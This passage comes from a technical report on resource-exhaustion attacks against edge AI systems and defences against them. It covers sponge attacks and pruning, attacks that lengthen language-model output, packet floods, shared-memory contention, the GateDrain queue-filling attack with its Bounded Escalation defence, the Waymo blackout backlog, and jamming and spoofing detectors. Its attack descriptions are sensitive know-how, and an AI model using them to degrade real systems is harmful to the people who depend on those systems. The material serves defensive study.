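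As a defence, they pruned the finished models, removing between 10% and 50% of either the individual weights or whole neurons. Removing 10% of the neurons clearly reduced energy use and delay while keeping similar accuracy. Heavier pruning lowered accuracy, especially when it removed whole neurons. Pruning individual weights generally reduced delay more and preserved accuracy better. But pruning also made the unpoisoned models more efficient, so part of the improvement doesn't come from countering the attack.

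The fourfold rise in energy used in the earlier battery example, and the fall to 1.3 times after pruning, appear to come from Gu and colleagues' summary of this study; Hasan and colleagues' text gives neither number. The battery calculation still shows how such a rise would affect a device, but the fourfold figure doesn't appear to be a measurement from a real wearable. A desktop graphics card is also a poor substitute for a wearable, since it doesn't normally save energy by skipping zeros.

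### Longer answers from small language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs the whole network for each token and stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. An attacker who can delay the end marker can therefore force extra work, and the amount depends mainly on the length limit, which is often generous. In NMTSloth, a study of machine translation, 1,370 of 1,455 publicly available models had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a normal translation needs.

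NMTSloth showed that changing a single character or token of the input can delay the end marker. On an ordinary processor, this increased processing time by 85% to 3,153%, depending on the model and the change. On a mobile device, the altered inputs drained more than 30 times as much battery as normal ones. That is a much larger effect than anyone has shown for sponge attacks on image classifiers.

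Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, write their answers in the same way. In *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of five such models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on a laptop graphics card, and of two of the five on a Jetson Orin NX as well. They did not attack the models, but their results show how much energy an attacker could waste.

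Each model's power draw hardly changed with the picture or the question, so the energy it used depended almost entirely on how long it ran. On the laptop card, writing one more token took 11 to 39 times as long as reading one more. On the Jetson, InternVL3-1B took 1.8 seconds to process a picture and question, whatever the picture showed. It then wrote for another 18 seconds if asked for a description, using 291 joules in total, but finished almost at once if asked for a single word, using 28 joules.

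The image's content also affected the length of the answer. For the same request and image size, energy use ranged from 104 to 428 joules, because the model tended to write more about scenes with more objects. An attacker might therefore raise energy use by putting the device in front of a cluttered scene.

No published study appears to have measured an attack on a vision-language model running on edge hardware. On other computers, an attack called Verbose Images made such models write about eight times as much as usual. If it had the same effect on InternVL3-1B, a description would take roughly two and a half minutes and use about 2,150 joules on the Jetson. A 40 watt-hour battery could power about 500 normal descriptions but fewer than 70 of these longer ones, assuming nothing else on the device drew power. These estimates are rough because the attack might work better or worse on this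 model, and a lower limit on output length would stop it earlier.

The same long answer uses more energy on some devices than on others. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) ran a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Each token used about 2 joules on the main processor and 0.7 joules on an added AI accelerator. Model size matters even more. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) used a Jetson AGX Orin to test language models that write out their reasoning. A model with 14 billion parameters used seven times as much energy per token as one with 1.5 billion.

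## How do floods of requests and shared hardware starve an edge system?

A system can run out of capacity even when none of its inputs is unusually hard to process. The extra work can come from network traffic, another program on the same board, or other devices that use the same server.

### Packets that take up processor time

When a packet reaches the search drone by Wi-Fi, the main processor interrupts its other work, checks the packet, and either passes it to a program or discards it. A flood of useless packets therefore takes processor time from the tracker and the flight software. It can also delay the detector, because the processor has to start each step of the neural network on the GPU. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) ran several copies of an image classifier at once on a Jetson Orin Nano. With more copies, rescheduling tasks on the processor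 and starting work on the GPU took more time in total.

A slow link limits how much processor time a flood can take, because it delivers fewer packets. Suppose the drone's processor needs 5 microseconds for each 64-byte packet. A Wi-Fi link that carries 11 megabits a second, as in the jamming test described earlier, can deliver at most about 21,000 such packets a second. Handling them all would take a tenth of one of the Orin Nano's six cores. The flood would fill the link long before it used up the processor's time, so the drone would lose contact with its server but keep detecting people. On the same link, a microcontroller that needed 50 microseconds per packet would have no time left for its model. A roadside gateway on a gigabit cable could receive almost 1.5 million small packets a second, enough to occupy seven cores at 5 microseconds each.

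Measurements of packet floods on drones and robots that run AI models are scarce, but a test with artificial processor load is a fairly close substitute. In *Wire-Level Interrupt-to-Decision Latency of On-Sensor MLC versus Host Inference* (2026), a small program on a Jetson Orin Nano read a motion sensor 208 times a second while other software kept the processor busy. The program reacted as quickly as it did without the load, because it needed very little processor time. But the board's power draw rose from 5.2 to 8.6 watts. At the higher draw, a battery powering only the board would last about 60% as long.

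Besides rate limits, Gu and colleagues list filters and spare capacity as the usual protections against floods. Filters work best in the router or access point, because a device that filters its own traffic still has to receive each packet before rejecting it.

### Keeping a radio awake

A battery-powered sensor saves energy by switching its radio off between messages, so an attack that keeps the radio on can drain the battery without touching the AI model. Pourghasem, Kirner and colleagues describe several forms of this attack on LoRaWAN, a common network standard for LoRa sensors, in *Multi-Attribute Physical-Layer Authentication Against Jamming and Battery-Depletion Attacks in LoRaWAN* (2026). A device that expects confirmation of a message stays awake while it waits, and may send the message again if no confirmation comes. Forcing devices to rejoin the network repeatedly makes them exchange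 more messages, and needless messages from the network make them turn on their receivers.

The LoRa camera node described earlier spends about two-thirds of its energy per picture on sending. If missing confirmations made it send every piece twice, it would use 1.66 times as much energy and its battery would last about 60% as long. If it sent every piece four times, the battery would last about a third as long. Even sending every piece twice shortens battery life more than quadrupling the detector's energy use, which leaves 69% of normal battery life, as calculated earlier.

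These figures are estimates. Pourghasem and colleagues added simulated attacks and battery levels to real radio records from a LoRaWAN network in the Czech city of Brno. The records contained no battery data, and the results don't show how fast a real attack would drain a sensor. Poor reception also makes sensors retransmit, and the resulting battery drain can look just like an attack.

### Programs that compete for memory

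On a Jetson, the main processor and the GPU share one memory, which can deliver a limited amount of data per second. A program that moves a lot of data can therefore slow down a model running on a different part of the chip.

In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, Swami and Chougule (2026) measured the effect of sharing hardware on a Jetson Orin Nano. They ran MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on the GPU while another program either put light pressure on the memory or kept writing to storage. The 99th percentile is the time that only the slowest 1% of runs exceed.

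| Other program | Average time (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) | Slowest run (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.23 | 1.28 | 3.92 |
| Light memory use | 1.47 | 1.61 | 6.79 |
| Writing to storage | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.88 |

Both programs slowed the model by about 20% on average, and writing to storage raised the 99th-percentile run time by about 80%. The slowest runs aren't directly comparable, because the three rows cover 500, 2,000 and 300 runs. Any of these delays would hardly affect the search drone, which has 35 ms of slack. A camera system that normally finishes in 30 ms would miss its 33 ms deadline if all its processing slowed by 20%.

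The more heavily a program uses shared memory, the more it can slow other programs on the same chip. *Protecting real-time GPU kernels on integrated CPU-GPU SoC platforms* (2017) found that programs on the main processor could make GPU calculations take up to three times as long on an older board, the Jetson TX2. A hostile program can also target the cache, a small, fast memory that the processor's cores share. The cache is divided into banks, each with its own limit on how many requests it can serve. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes an attack that flooded a single bank and made a program on another core up to ten times slower. The victim had its own core and its own section of the cache, but its data passed through the same bank.

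In *Analysis and Mitigation of Shared Resource Contention on Heterogeneous Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2023) tested such attacks on software that a drone could need if its GNSS receiver is jammed. The software uses camera images to track the camera's position and build a map at the same time. They ran it on a Jetson Nano with recorded drone flights at 20 frames a second. The hostile programs had the lowest priority and couldn't interrupt the positioning software, yet they increased its position error by up to 4 metres. When a neural network was also running, the most effective attack made the software drop most of its frames and fail to produce a flight path. They restored the performance they wanted by limiting how much data other programs could move.

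An AI model can also slow down other programs that share its hardware. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran a language model on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer with shared memory, alongside four tasks that a robot might need, such as mapping obstacles and estimating distances. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while the model was generating text. The tasks didn't slow down in the same test on a server with an H200, a data-centre GPU with its own memory.

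The model reads about 15 gigabytes from memory for every token it writes, while each robot task moves at most 1.6 gigabytes per round. The GPU also makes thousands of memory requests at once, so the CPU's few requests have to wait. A program that could read 30 gigabytes a second on its own could read only 6.6 while the model was running. Limiting the model to a sixth of the GPU's computing units barely helped the robot tasks.

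This is good evidence that the same work can do more harm on edge hardware, although Zhang and Ma didn't test an attack. An attack that lengthens a language model's answers could therefore slow a robot's obstacle avoidance for as long as the model keeps generating text. Their solution splits each run of the model into groups of layers and pauses between them. Before starting the next group, it checks whether reading that group's data would make any waiting robot task late. It was the only method they tested that consistently kept the robot tasks within the 2% target for missed deadlines while a model that interpreted camera images also met its deadlines.

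### Why waiting times shoot up near capacity

A server that needs an average of 27.4 ms per request can handle about 36.5 requests a second. Requests arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a backlog can form even when the server has spare capacity on average. When the server is 90% busy, it can clear only 3.65 more requests a second than arrive, so a backlog of ten takes nearly 3 seconds to disappear.

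A standard formula gives the average wait when requests arrive at random and their processing times vary widely:

*W* = *ρ* / [*μ* · (1 − *ρ*)]

Here *μ* is the number of requests the server can handle per second, and *ρ* is the share of that capacity in use. As *ρ* approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. For a server that handles 36.5 requests a second, the formula gives these waits:

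| Capacity in use | Average wait (ms) |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 27 |
| 63% | 47 |
| 80% | 110 |
| 90% | 247 |
| 95% | 521 |
| 99% | 2,712 |

When a server is nearly at capacity, an attacker can delay everyone's requests by seconds with a small amount of extra work that would do almost no harm at half load.

### How altered pictures fill the queue

*GateDrain*, the attack on confidence gates, pushes a server towards this limit. Both of its models sort tiny pictures into 100 classes. The small one ran in 1.3 ms on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, and the large one ran in 27.4 ms on an A100. The gate compares the probabilities of the small model's two most likely answers and offloads the picture to the server if they differ by less than 0.72. If the small model gives "fox" 80% and "wolf" 15%, the difference is 0.65, so the picture is offloaded.

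The attack alters each picture to shrink that difference. Changing colour values by at most 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, raised the share of 1,000 test pictures sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. Changes of at most 1 worked just as well. Random noise reached 91% only with changes of 16.

The strongest version of the attack requires full knowledge of the small model. Adding one fixed pattern, prepared in advance, to every picture raised the share sent to the server from 46% to 79%. An attacker who could see only whether a picture went to the server raised the share to 88.5% by trying up to 30 random patterns on each picture. An attacker who can choose which pictures to submit may not need to alter them, because nearly half of ordinary pictures already go to the server.

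The altered pictures also caused more wrong answers. The small model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 28.8%. The large model's accuracy was 82.4% on the pictures that the attack sent to the server, compared with 90.6% on the originals.

Suppose that all users together submit 50 pictures a second. Normally about 46% of them, or 23 a second, go to the server, which is then 63% busy. If a share *φ* of the pictures comes from attackers and all of those go to the server, it reaches its capacity when

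50 · [(1 − *φ*) · 0.46 + *φ*] = 36.5

which gives

*φ* = (36.5/50 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.27 / 0.54 = 0.5

Attackers must therefore supply about half the pictures. The 25 legitimate pictures a second produce 11.5 requests and the 25 altered ones produce 25, for a total of 36.5. This share depends heavily on how busy the server already is. Attackers would need to supply only 27% of the pictures at 60 pictures a second, but 84% at 40.

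In a simulation based on the A100's measured processing times, the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests was 165 ms without an attack. It rose to 834 ms when attackers supplied 40% of the pictures and 1,738 ms when they supplied half. Larger shares hardly changed the delay, because the queue held only 64 requests and the server rejected the rest. A full queue took about 1.75 seconds to process. The average computing time per picture only doubled, so most of the delay came from waiting in the queue.

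The increase also depends on when requests arrive. In this table, attackers supply half the pictures.

| Arrival pattern | Normal delay (ms) | Delay under attack (ms) | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 166 | 1,737 | 10.5 times |
| Regular, all users at once | 757 | 1,712 | 2.3 times |
| Regular, at different times | 133 | 1,702 | 12.8 times |
| Batches of four | 302 | 1,643 | 5.4 times |

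The delay under attack is about 1.7 seconds in every row because the queue is full. The ratios differ because the normal delays differ. When all users send their pictures at the same moment, they already wait for one another, so the attack adds less. Regular arrivals at different times give the lowest normal delay and so the largest ratio. With random arrivals and a less busy server, the ratio was much smaller, at 1.6 for 30 pictures a second and 2.7 for 40.

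The simulation covers a single server that handles one picture at a time. A real service could process several together or add machines, and its users would also face network delays. *GateDrain* changed the pixels digitally and didn't test whether the changes would work through a camera. An attacker would find it hard to control half the traffic in a drone fleet with one operator, but easier in a service that anybody can use.

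### Limiting what the server accepts

Limits inside the perception software don't help here, because each offloaded picture takes the server an ordinary amount of work to process. *GateDrain* proposes a defence called Bounded Escalation, which limits how many pictures the server accepts without trying to recognise altered ones. If the server rejects a picture, the user gets the answer the small model has already produced.

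Each user first gets an allowance of 0.69 offloads a second, with short bursts of up to five. This limit stops an attacker who sends every request from one account, but not one who spreads them over many. In the test, 25 attackers used 250 identities between them, each offloading a picture only once every ten seconds on average.

The defence therefore also favours authenticated users, whose identity the server has checked. It reserves 32 of the queue's 64 places for them and processes their requests first. An optional cap limits unauthenticated users to a combined total of about 15 offloads a second. The table shows 99th-percentile delays during the attack with 250 identities.

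| Defence | Delay for authenticated users (ms) | Delay for all legitimate users (ms) | Legitimate unauthenticated offloads rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,738 | 1,738 | 0.8% |
| Individual allowances only | 1,730 | 1,729 | 1.8% |
| Reserved places only | 886 | 878 | 1.9% |
| Priority only | 77 | 5,262 | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the overall cap | 77 | 1,600 | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the overall cap | 72 | 85 | 52.1% |

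Priority alone protects authenticated users but makes everyone else wait much longer than they would with no defence. The overall cap shortens the queue for both groups by rejecting more than half of unauthenticated users' legitimate offloads.

A short calculation explains that figure. The 13 legitimate unauthenticated users send about 6 offloads a second, and the attackers send 25. The cap lets through about 15 of these 31, or 48%, whether or not they are legitimate. *GateDrain* estimates that the rejections lower accuracy across all legitimate users from 89.7% to 85.5%. Nearly all of that loss affects the unauthenticated users, who make up about half of legitimate users, so their accuracy drops by roughly 8 points.

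Raising the cap to 32 offloads a second reduced these rejections to about 3%, but the delay for all legitimate users rose back to 1.5 seconds. Most of the reduction in delay comes from the lower cap, which gave a delay of 94 ms and about the same share of rejections without the allowances, reserved places or priority. These other measures matter mainly when the cap is high, because they then keep authenticated users' delays below 80 ms.

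A drone operator can give every drone its own credentials, so this defence suits a private fleet better than a public service. However, *GateDrain* doesn't cover stolen credentials or floods from authenticated devices.

*GateDrain* also tested whether cleaning up each picture before it reaches the small model would stop the attack. The twelve settings included JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise, blurring-type filters and random resizing. Against an attacker who didn't know about the cleaning, the best setting, strong JPEG compression, lowered offloading only from 99.9% to 85.6%. When the attacker took the cleaning into account, every setting still sent at least 99.8% of pictures to the server.

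Cleaning also degrades normal pictures, which lowers the small model's confidence in its predictions. The strongest settings reduced its accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised offloading of normal pictures by up to 7.5 points, so a defence meant to protect the server can add to its load.

### The San Francisco power cut

A queue can fill up much the same way without an attacker. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

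Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of a power cut. The power cut also caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog and delayed the answers.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that some lights went out as early as noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers took longer, leaving some cars waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

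Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and the company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. The total includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers, so it isn't a count of cars waiting for confirmation. The filing doesn't give the number of requests or remote workers, so it doesn't show how far demand exceeded capacity.

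The overload also affected emergency services. Waymo attributed slow answers on its hotline for first responders to the surge in requests, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency workers spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case. A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders' vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

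Like the users in the *GateDrain* simulation, Waymo's cars handled most cases alone and sent doubtful ones to a shared service with limited capacity. A single event made many cars need help at once, so average demand on ordinary days would have been a poor guide to how many remote workers were needed. The main difference is that when help is late, Bounded Escalation immediately returns the small model's answer, whereas Waymo's cars waited. Waiting is safer than guessing at a junction, but it blocks the road.

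Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more information, so they send fewer confirmation requests.

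## How can a small device tell that it is under attack?

Many detectors compare two measurements that normally change together and raise an alarm when they stop doing so, because a single measurement can look the same during an attack as in ordinary use. For example, a GNSS receiver loses satellite signals in a tunnel as well as when it is jammed, and a tracker slows down on a busy street as well as during a latency attack.

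### Signs of a jammed GNSS receiver

A GNSS receiver already measures the signal-to-noise ratio of each satellite's signal. Jamming lowers this ratio, and so does a tree or a building. But an obstacle usually weakens only the signals from satellites behind it, while jamming tends to lower the ratio for all satellites at once.

The receiver's gain also helps to distinguish interference from an obstacle. A receiver amplifies whatever reaches its antenna until it fills the range of the electronics that digitise it. Because satellite signals are much weaker than the thermal noise, the total power hardly changes when a building blocks them, and the gain stays about the same. Interference adds power, so the receiver turns the gain down. A low signal-to-noise ratio therefore suggests an obstacle if the gain is normal and interference if it is reduced, though a faulty transmitter nearby can have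 the same effect as a jammer.

Spoofing can leave both measurements looking normal, because false signals can closely match the strength of real ones. The drone then has to check whether the position itself is plausible. Its software can use the motion sensors to estimate how far the drone has moved since the last position, and compare that with the distance GNSS reports. A GNSS jump of 200 metres in one second would show that something is wrong.

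### From prediction error to alarm

Many drones combine their sensors with a Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. It predicts the drone's position from the previous estimate and the motion sensors, then corrects the prediction using the new GNSS position. The filter also calculates how uncertain the prediction is. Silva (2026), in *A Security-Aware Edge Artificial Intelligence Framework for Robust Autonomous Decision-Making*, uses the difference between the measured and predicted positions, *r*, to detect attacks on a drone. For a single measurement, the anomaly score is

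*ε* = *r*² / *S*

where *S* is the variance that the filter expects *r* to have. With several measurements, *r* becomes a list and *S* a matrix.

Suppose the standard error is 1.5 metres for the prediction and 2 metres for the GNSS position. Then *S* is 1.5² + 2² = 6.25, so a 5-metre difference gives a score of 4 and a 7.5-metre difference gives 9. If the errors follow a bell curve, the score follows a chi-square distribution and exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. A threshold of 6.63 would trigger an alarm when the two positions differ by more than about 6.4 metres. Silva uses the same 99% confidence level.

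The alarm limit in metres grows with the filter's uncertainty. If jamming blocked GNSS until the prediction's standard error reached 20 metres, the alarm would not trigger until the difference between the GNSS position and the prediction passed about 52 metres. An attacker can exploit this by jamming first and spoofing afterwards.

A slow attack can also get past the filter. In the example, each correction moves the estimate 36% of the way towards the GNSS position (2.25/6.25). If false signals shift that position by half a metre per update, the difference between the estimate and the GNSS position settles at about 1.4 metres, where each correction (36% of 1.4) equals the half-metre shift. The score stays near 0.3 while the filter follows the false signals, and after 100 updates the drone's estimated position is almost 50 metres off.

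Silva tested the method on a quadrotor with a Jetson Nano, using software to add a gradually growing error to the GNSS data. The whole system detected 92% of these attacks, after 180 ms on average, with a false-positive rate of 4.1%. The sensor checks alone detected 78%, and a second layer that rejects unsafe flight commands accounted for the other 14 percentage points. But the reported detection rate was still 42% with all the security functions switched off, so it isn't clear what counted as a detection. Each type of attack was tested in only 20 flights of about five minutes, and none involved interference with the radio link.

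Researchers at East Texas A&M University instead tried to recognise a spoofed drone from its movement alone. According to Harrison's *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (2026), they used records of 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. They kept 22 whole flights for testing and compared eight AI models. The best models had already been trained on other data recorded over time. One of these, Chronos, used only ten consecutive readings and scored 97.5% on a measure that combines the share of abnormal sequences it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.

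The models used speed, direction and time but no GNSS data, so they presumably detected how a drone moves when its flight software reacts to a false position. Another drone might react differently. The test covered spoofing but not jamming, and the models ran on recorded flights rather than on a drone in the air.

### Strong signal, lost packets

*A Survey on Wireless Security* describes two simple tests for a constant jammer. A receiver can add up the energy it picks up over a period and compare the total with a threshold, or it can measure the share of packets it fails to decode. Neither test is enough alone, because a busy device nearby also raises the energy, and a drone that flies too far from its base station also loses packets.

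In *The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks*, Xu, Trappe and colleagues (2005) proposed that when many packets are lost, the receiver should check whether the signal strength explains the loss.

| Signal strength | Packets lost | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Few | Normal operation |
| Weak | Many | Distance or an obstacle |
| Strong | Many | Jamming, or heavy traffic from other devices |

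They also proposed using location for the same purpose, because a device close to its neighbour should receive most of that neighbour's packets.

Kornemann and colleagues argue that detectors based on packet loss don't suit places where ordinary interference regularly destroys packets, and that fixed thresholds make this problem worse. They prefer detectors based on the signal-to-noise ratio.

A reactive jammer needs time to react, so it usually damages the end of a packet and leaves the start intact. A receiver can use the quality of the start to estimate how many packets should get through, and flag possible jamming if far fewer do.

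### Blank regions in camera and lidar data

A camera's software can count the pixels at the maximum value of 255 or measure the contrast in each part of the picture. Even a simple brightness check would prevent the search drone described earlier from marking an area as searched after receiving a black frame. Lidar software can look for a sector where reflections have suddenly disappeared.

Low sun, fog and a dirty lens can leave the same gaps in sensor data as an attack. Comparing the sensors helps, because glare that hides a tree from the camera doesn't usually hide it from the lidar. But to tell which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong, the system needs a third source, such as radar, or a record of what was there a moment ago.

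### Signs of overload

Reading a clock before and after each stage takes almost no processing time, and it can reveal an attack before the system misses a deadline. In one *TrackFlood* drive, the attack more than tripled the tracker's running time, an increase that was easy to measure but too small to make the system miss its 33 ms deadline. A crowd of real pedestrians would also slow the tracker, so time alone can't identify an attack. TrackShield, the defence that limits work inside the tracker, uses an anomaly score.

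A queue that keeps growing on a server means requests are arriving faster than the server can finish them. The device can also watch how often it offloads pictures to the server, but a run of offloads may not mean an attack, because consecutive camera frames are closely related and one difficult scene can easily send ten in a row. In the *GateDrain* experiment, 46.3% of ordinary pictures went to the server, so if the pictures were unrelated, ten in a row would go there only about once in 2,200 tries.

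Measuring power draw can reveal extra load that timing misses. In the Jetson motion-sensor test described earlier, extra load raised the board's power draw by about two-thirds without slowing the program being timed. *AdvScan* (2026) uses much finer power measurements on microcontrollers to detect images altered to fool a model. It detected them with 99.98% accuracy but did not test for overload.

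Software can also look for a sponge attack by measuring activation sparsity, the share of zeros in a layer's output, and comparing it with a normal range. That range has to come from a trusted copy of the model, because a model poisoned during training produces too few zeros from the day it is installed, and comparing it with its own history would show nothing unusual.

### Learned detectors on small hardware

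Engineers can train a model on examples of normal and jammed signals instead of setting thresholds by hand. In *Jamming Detection in IoT Wireless Networks* (2022), a Raspberry Pi with a programmable radio receiver ran a small neural network that classified Wi-Fi signal-strength readings as normal, constant jamming or periodic jamming.

*CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed measurement that many cheap Wi-Fi chips already make. The receiver measures how the signal has changed in each of 52 narrow frequency bands, which shows where in the channel the interference lies. A tiny neural network on an ESP32-C6, a 160-megahertz microcontroller, first checks the last 32 packets, or about 8 seconds of data. If they look suspicious, three larger models on a Jetson Orin Nano classify them as a known attack, an unknown attack or normal traffic.

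*Leveraging Lightweight Machine Learning for RF Jamming Detection in Mobile ad-hoc Networks* (Bessouf, Baadache and Semchedine, 2026) matches its jamming detection model to the device. Small sensors use ten short decision trees that vote on the answer, phones and drones use 70 deeper trees, and servers use a larger model. Their accuracies were 85.6%, 88.8% and 97.8%, respectively. Devices switch models according to their battery, their workload and the model's confidence. Switching cut energy use by 66.9% compared with running the largest model everywhere, but lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 89.6%.

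In the LoRaWAN study, Pourghasem and colleagues put the detector on the network server to detect both jamming and battery attacks. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.826, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks caught.

| Detector | Result | Size or memory | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi classifier, as retested for CITADEL | 99.9% of known attacks, 55.9% of new ones, 5.8% false positives | 913,000 parameters | 0.9 ms on a Jetson |
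| CITADEL, first stage | 100% of known attacks, 8.6% false positives | under 17 kilobytes of working memory | 9.4–16.7 ms on the ESP32-C6 |
| CITADEL, both stages | 100% of known attacks, 97.1% of new ones, 0.4% false positives | 20.4 megabytes at peak | 14.2 ms on a Jetson |
| Bessouf and colleagues, smallest model | 85.6% accuracy | for devices with up to 512 megabytes | 13–42 ms listed for a Raspberry Pi 4, Pi Zero and ESP32 |
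| Bessouf and colleagues, largest model | 97.8% accuracy | for devices with over 2 gigabytes | 81 ms, mostly network delay |
| Pourghasem and colleagues | F1 score of 0.826 | 0.118 megabytes | 0.0013 ms, profiled for a server |

These results aren't directly comparable, and some are weaker than they look. Bouferroum and colleagues rebuilt the Raspberry Pi classifier and trained it on their own frequency-band data instead of signal-strength readings, so the retest doesn't show how well the original worked. But it shows a common weakness of classifiers with only a few categories. They have to label a new kind of jamming as one of those categories, and may label it "normal".

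Bessouf and colleagues list delays for three small devices but say they ran all their tests on a laptop, so the delays are probably estimates. Their models use features of the raw radio signal. According to Bouferroum and colleagues, capturing raw signals takes a dedicated receiver that doesn't work with ordinary microcontrollers. The ESP32 is an ordinary microcontroller, so the delay listed for it is especially doubtful.

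The LoRaWAN study used real records from 1,921 devices and created the jammed examples by giving some records signal strengths outside the normal range. Two fixed limits on signal strength should therefore catch every jammed record, yet the best models caught only about 76%.

*A Heterogeneous Neural Network Accelerator for End-to-End Multitask RF Signal Recognition* (2026) reports that recent classifiers identify several types of GNSS jammer with 90–99% accuracy, but that many take several seconds or need a GPU. *Dictionary-Based Contrastive Learning for GNSS Jamming Detection* (2025) reports shrinking a classifier from over 40 megabytes to about 10 while keeping its accuracy above 90% in simulation. The smaller version would fit on a Jetson or a Raspberry Pi but not on most microcontrollers.

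### Eighty-six false alarms a day

A detector that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 86 false alarms a day. The search drone would average two or three per 40-minute flight. If somebody jammed one flight in a hundred, the operator would see about 240 false alarms for each real attack and would probably start to ignore the alarms.

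One solution is to wait for several alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million, so this would happen about once every 12 days. Three in a row would happen about once in 32 years.

Errors often aren't independent, because whatever caused the first false alarm may still be there a second later. The table also shows what happens if half of all false alarms are followed by another.

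| Alarms required in a row | False alarms a day, independent errors | False alarms a day, correlated errors | Delay if every check catches the attack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 86 | 86 | up to 1 second |
| 2 | 0.09 | 43 | up to 2 seconds |
| 3 | 0.00009 | 22 | up to 3 seconds |

At 30 km/h, the drone flies 25 metres in 3 seconds. The delay can also be longer than the table shows, because a detector that catches an attack in 90% of checks will raise an alarm on all of the first three checks only 73% of the time.

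CITADEL has a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which is low for this field, but it makes about four decisions a second, so each sensor would average nearly 1,400 false alarms a day. Each decision shares 31 of its 32 packets with the previous one, so many of these alarms would come in clusters. Requiring three alarms in a row would add less than a second of delay, but would probably remove few false alarms. Checking again once all 32 packets are new would help more, but that takes 8 seconds.

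The choice of threshold also trades false alarms against missed attacks. Bouferroum and colleagues set the threshold of CITADEL's first stage so that the stage would send less than 10% of normal data to the Jetson. In the test, it sent 8.6% of normal data and caught every known attack. With a higher threshold, it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of normal data but missed 0.5% of attacks.

A detector can reduce false alarms without waiting by requiring two different signs at once. A tree may lower the signal-to-noise ratio and a gust may disturb the motion sensors, but neither is likely to reduce the GNSS receiver's gain as well. However, the detector would miss any attack that causes only one of the signs.

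### What detection costs the device

A detector uses the same processor and battery it is supposed to protect. *AdvScan* needs about 1.64 ms to check an inference that takes 0.96 ms. If the device holds back each answer until the check is finished, it takes 2.7 times as long to respond.

If the search drone ran both stages of CITADEL on its own Jetson, in sequence with its object detector, each frame would take about 29 ms instead of 15, and the slack would fall from 35 ms to 21. An attack could then cause a missed deadline by making the tracker about 15 times slower, rather than 24. Even at four full checks a second, CITADEL would add only about 0.4 watts to the board's 12.

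The drone could run the check alongside other work, and in normal conditions the first stage would make most of the second stage's work unnecessary. During an attack, though, every check goes to the second stage. An attacker who combined jamming with a latency attack would therefore make the detector busiest just when the tracker needed more time.

### Asking for help over a jammed link

Several of these detectors depend on the connection that a jammer attacks. In *JamShield*, Panitsas, Yigit and colleagues (2025) collect 40 measurements from Wi-Fi devices every half second and analyse the 20 most useful on a server with a 24-core processor and four GPUs. They assume that the jammer disrupts communication between the devices but doesn't stop the measurements from reaching the server.

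In the system by Bessouf and colleagues, a device with low confidence is supposed to switch to a better model if the network is stable. If the network is unstable, the device is supposed to request help from the cloud, which is the option least likely to work. A small sensor cut off by jamming may therefore have to rely on the model with 85.6% accuracy. Pourghasem and colleagues' detector has a similar blind spot, because a packet that jamming destroys is never recorded on the server.

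Bouferroum and colleagues note that if a jammer is powerful enough to cut a link completely, the loss of the link is enough to reveal it. This works quickly for a drone that sends data many times a second. If a sensor reports once an hour, the server may take an hour to detect the loss, which could also be caused by a dead battery.

The device has more options if it detects the jammer early. Hanegraaf, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2025), in *Weak-Jamming Detection in IEEE 802.11 Networks*, point out that most detectors react only after jamming has disrupted the link. Their detector looks for interference while fewer than 1% of received bits are wrong. At that stage, a drone flying towards a jammer can still warn its operator or turn back.

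A device can detect jamming by converting raw radio samples into images and classifying them with a neural network. One version of the network is trained on both normal and jammed signals, and another only on normal ones. In tests indoors, in a garden and in an open field, both could detect weak jamming, but the version trained on both kinds of signal did better in the hardest conditions. The method needs access to raw samples, which many cheap radios don't provide.

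### Will it work somewhere else?

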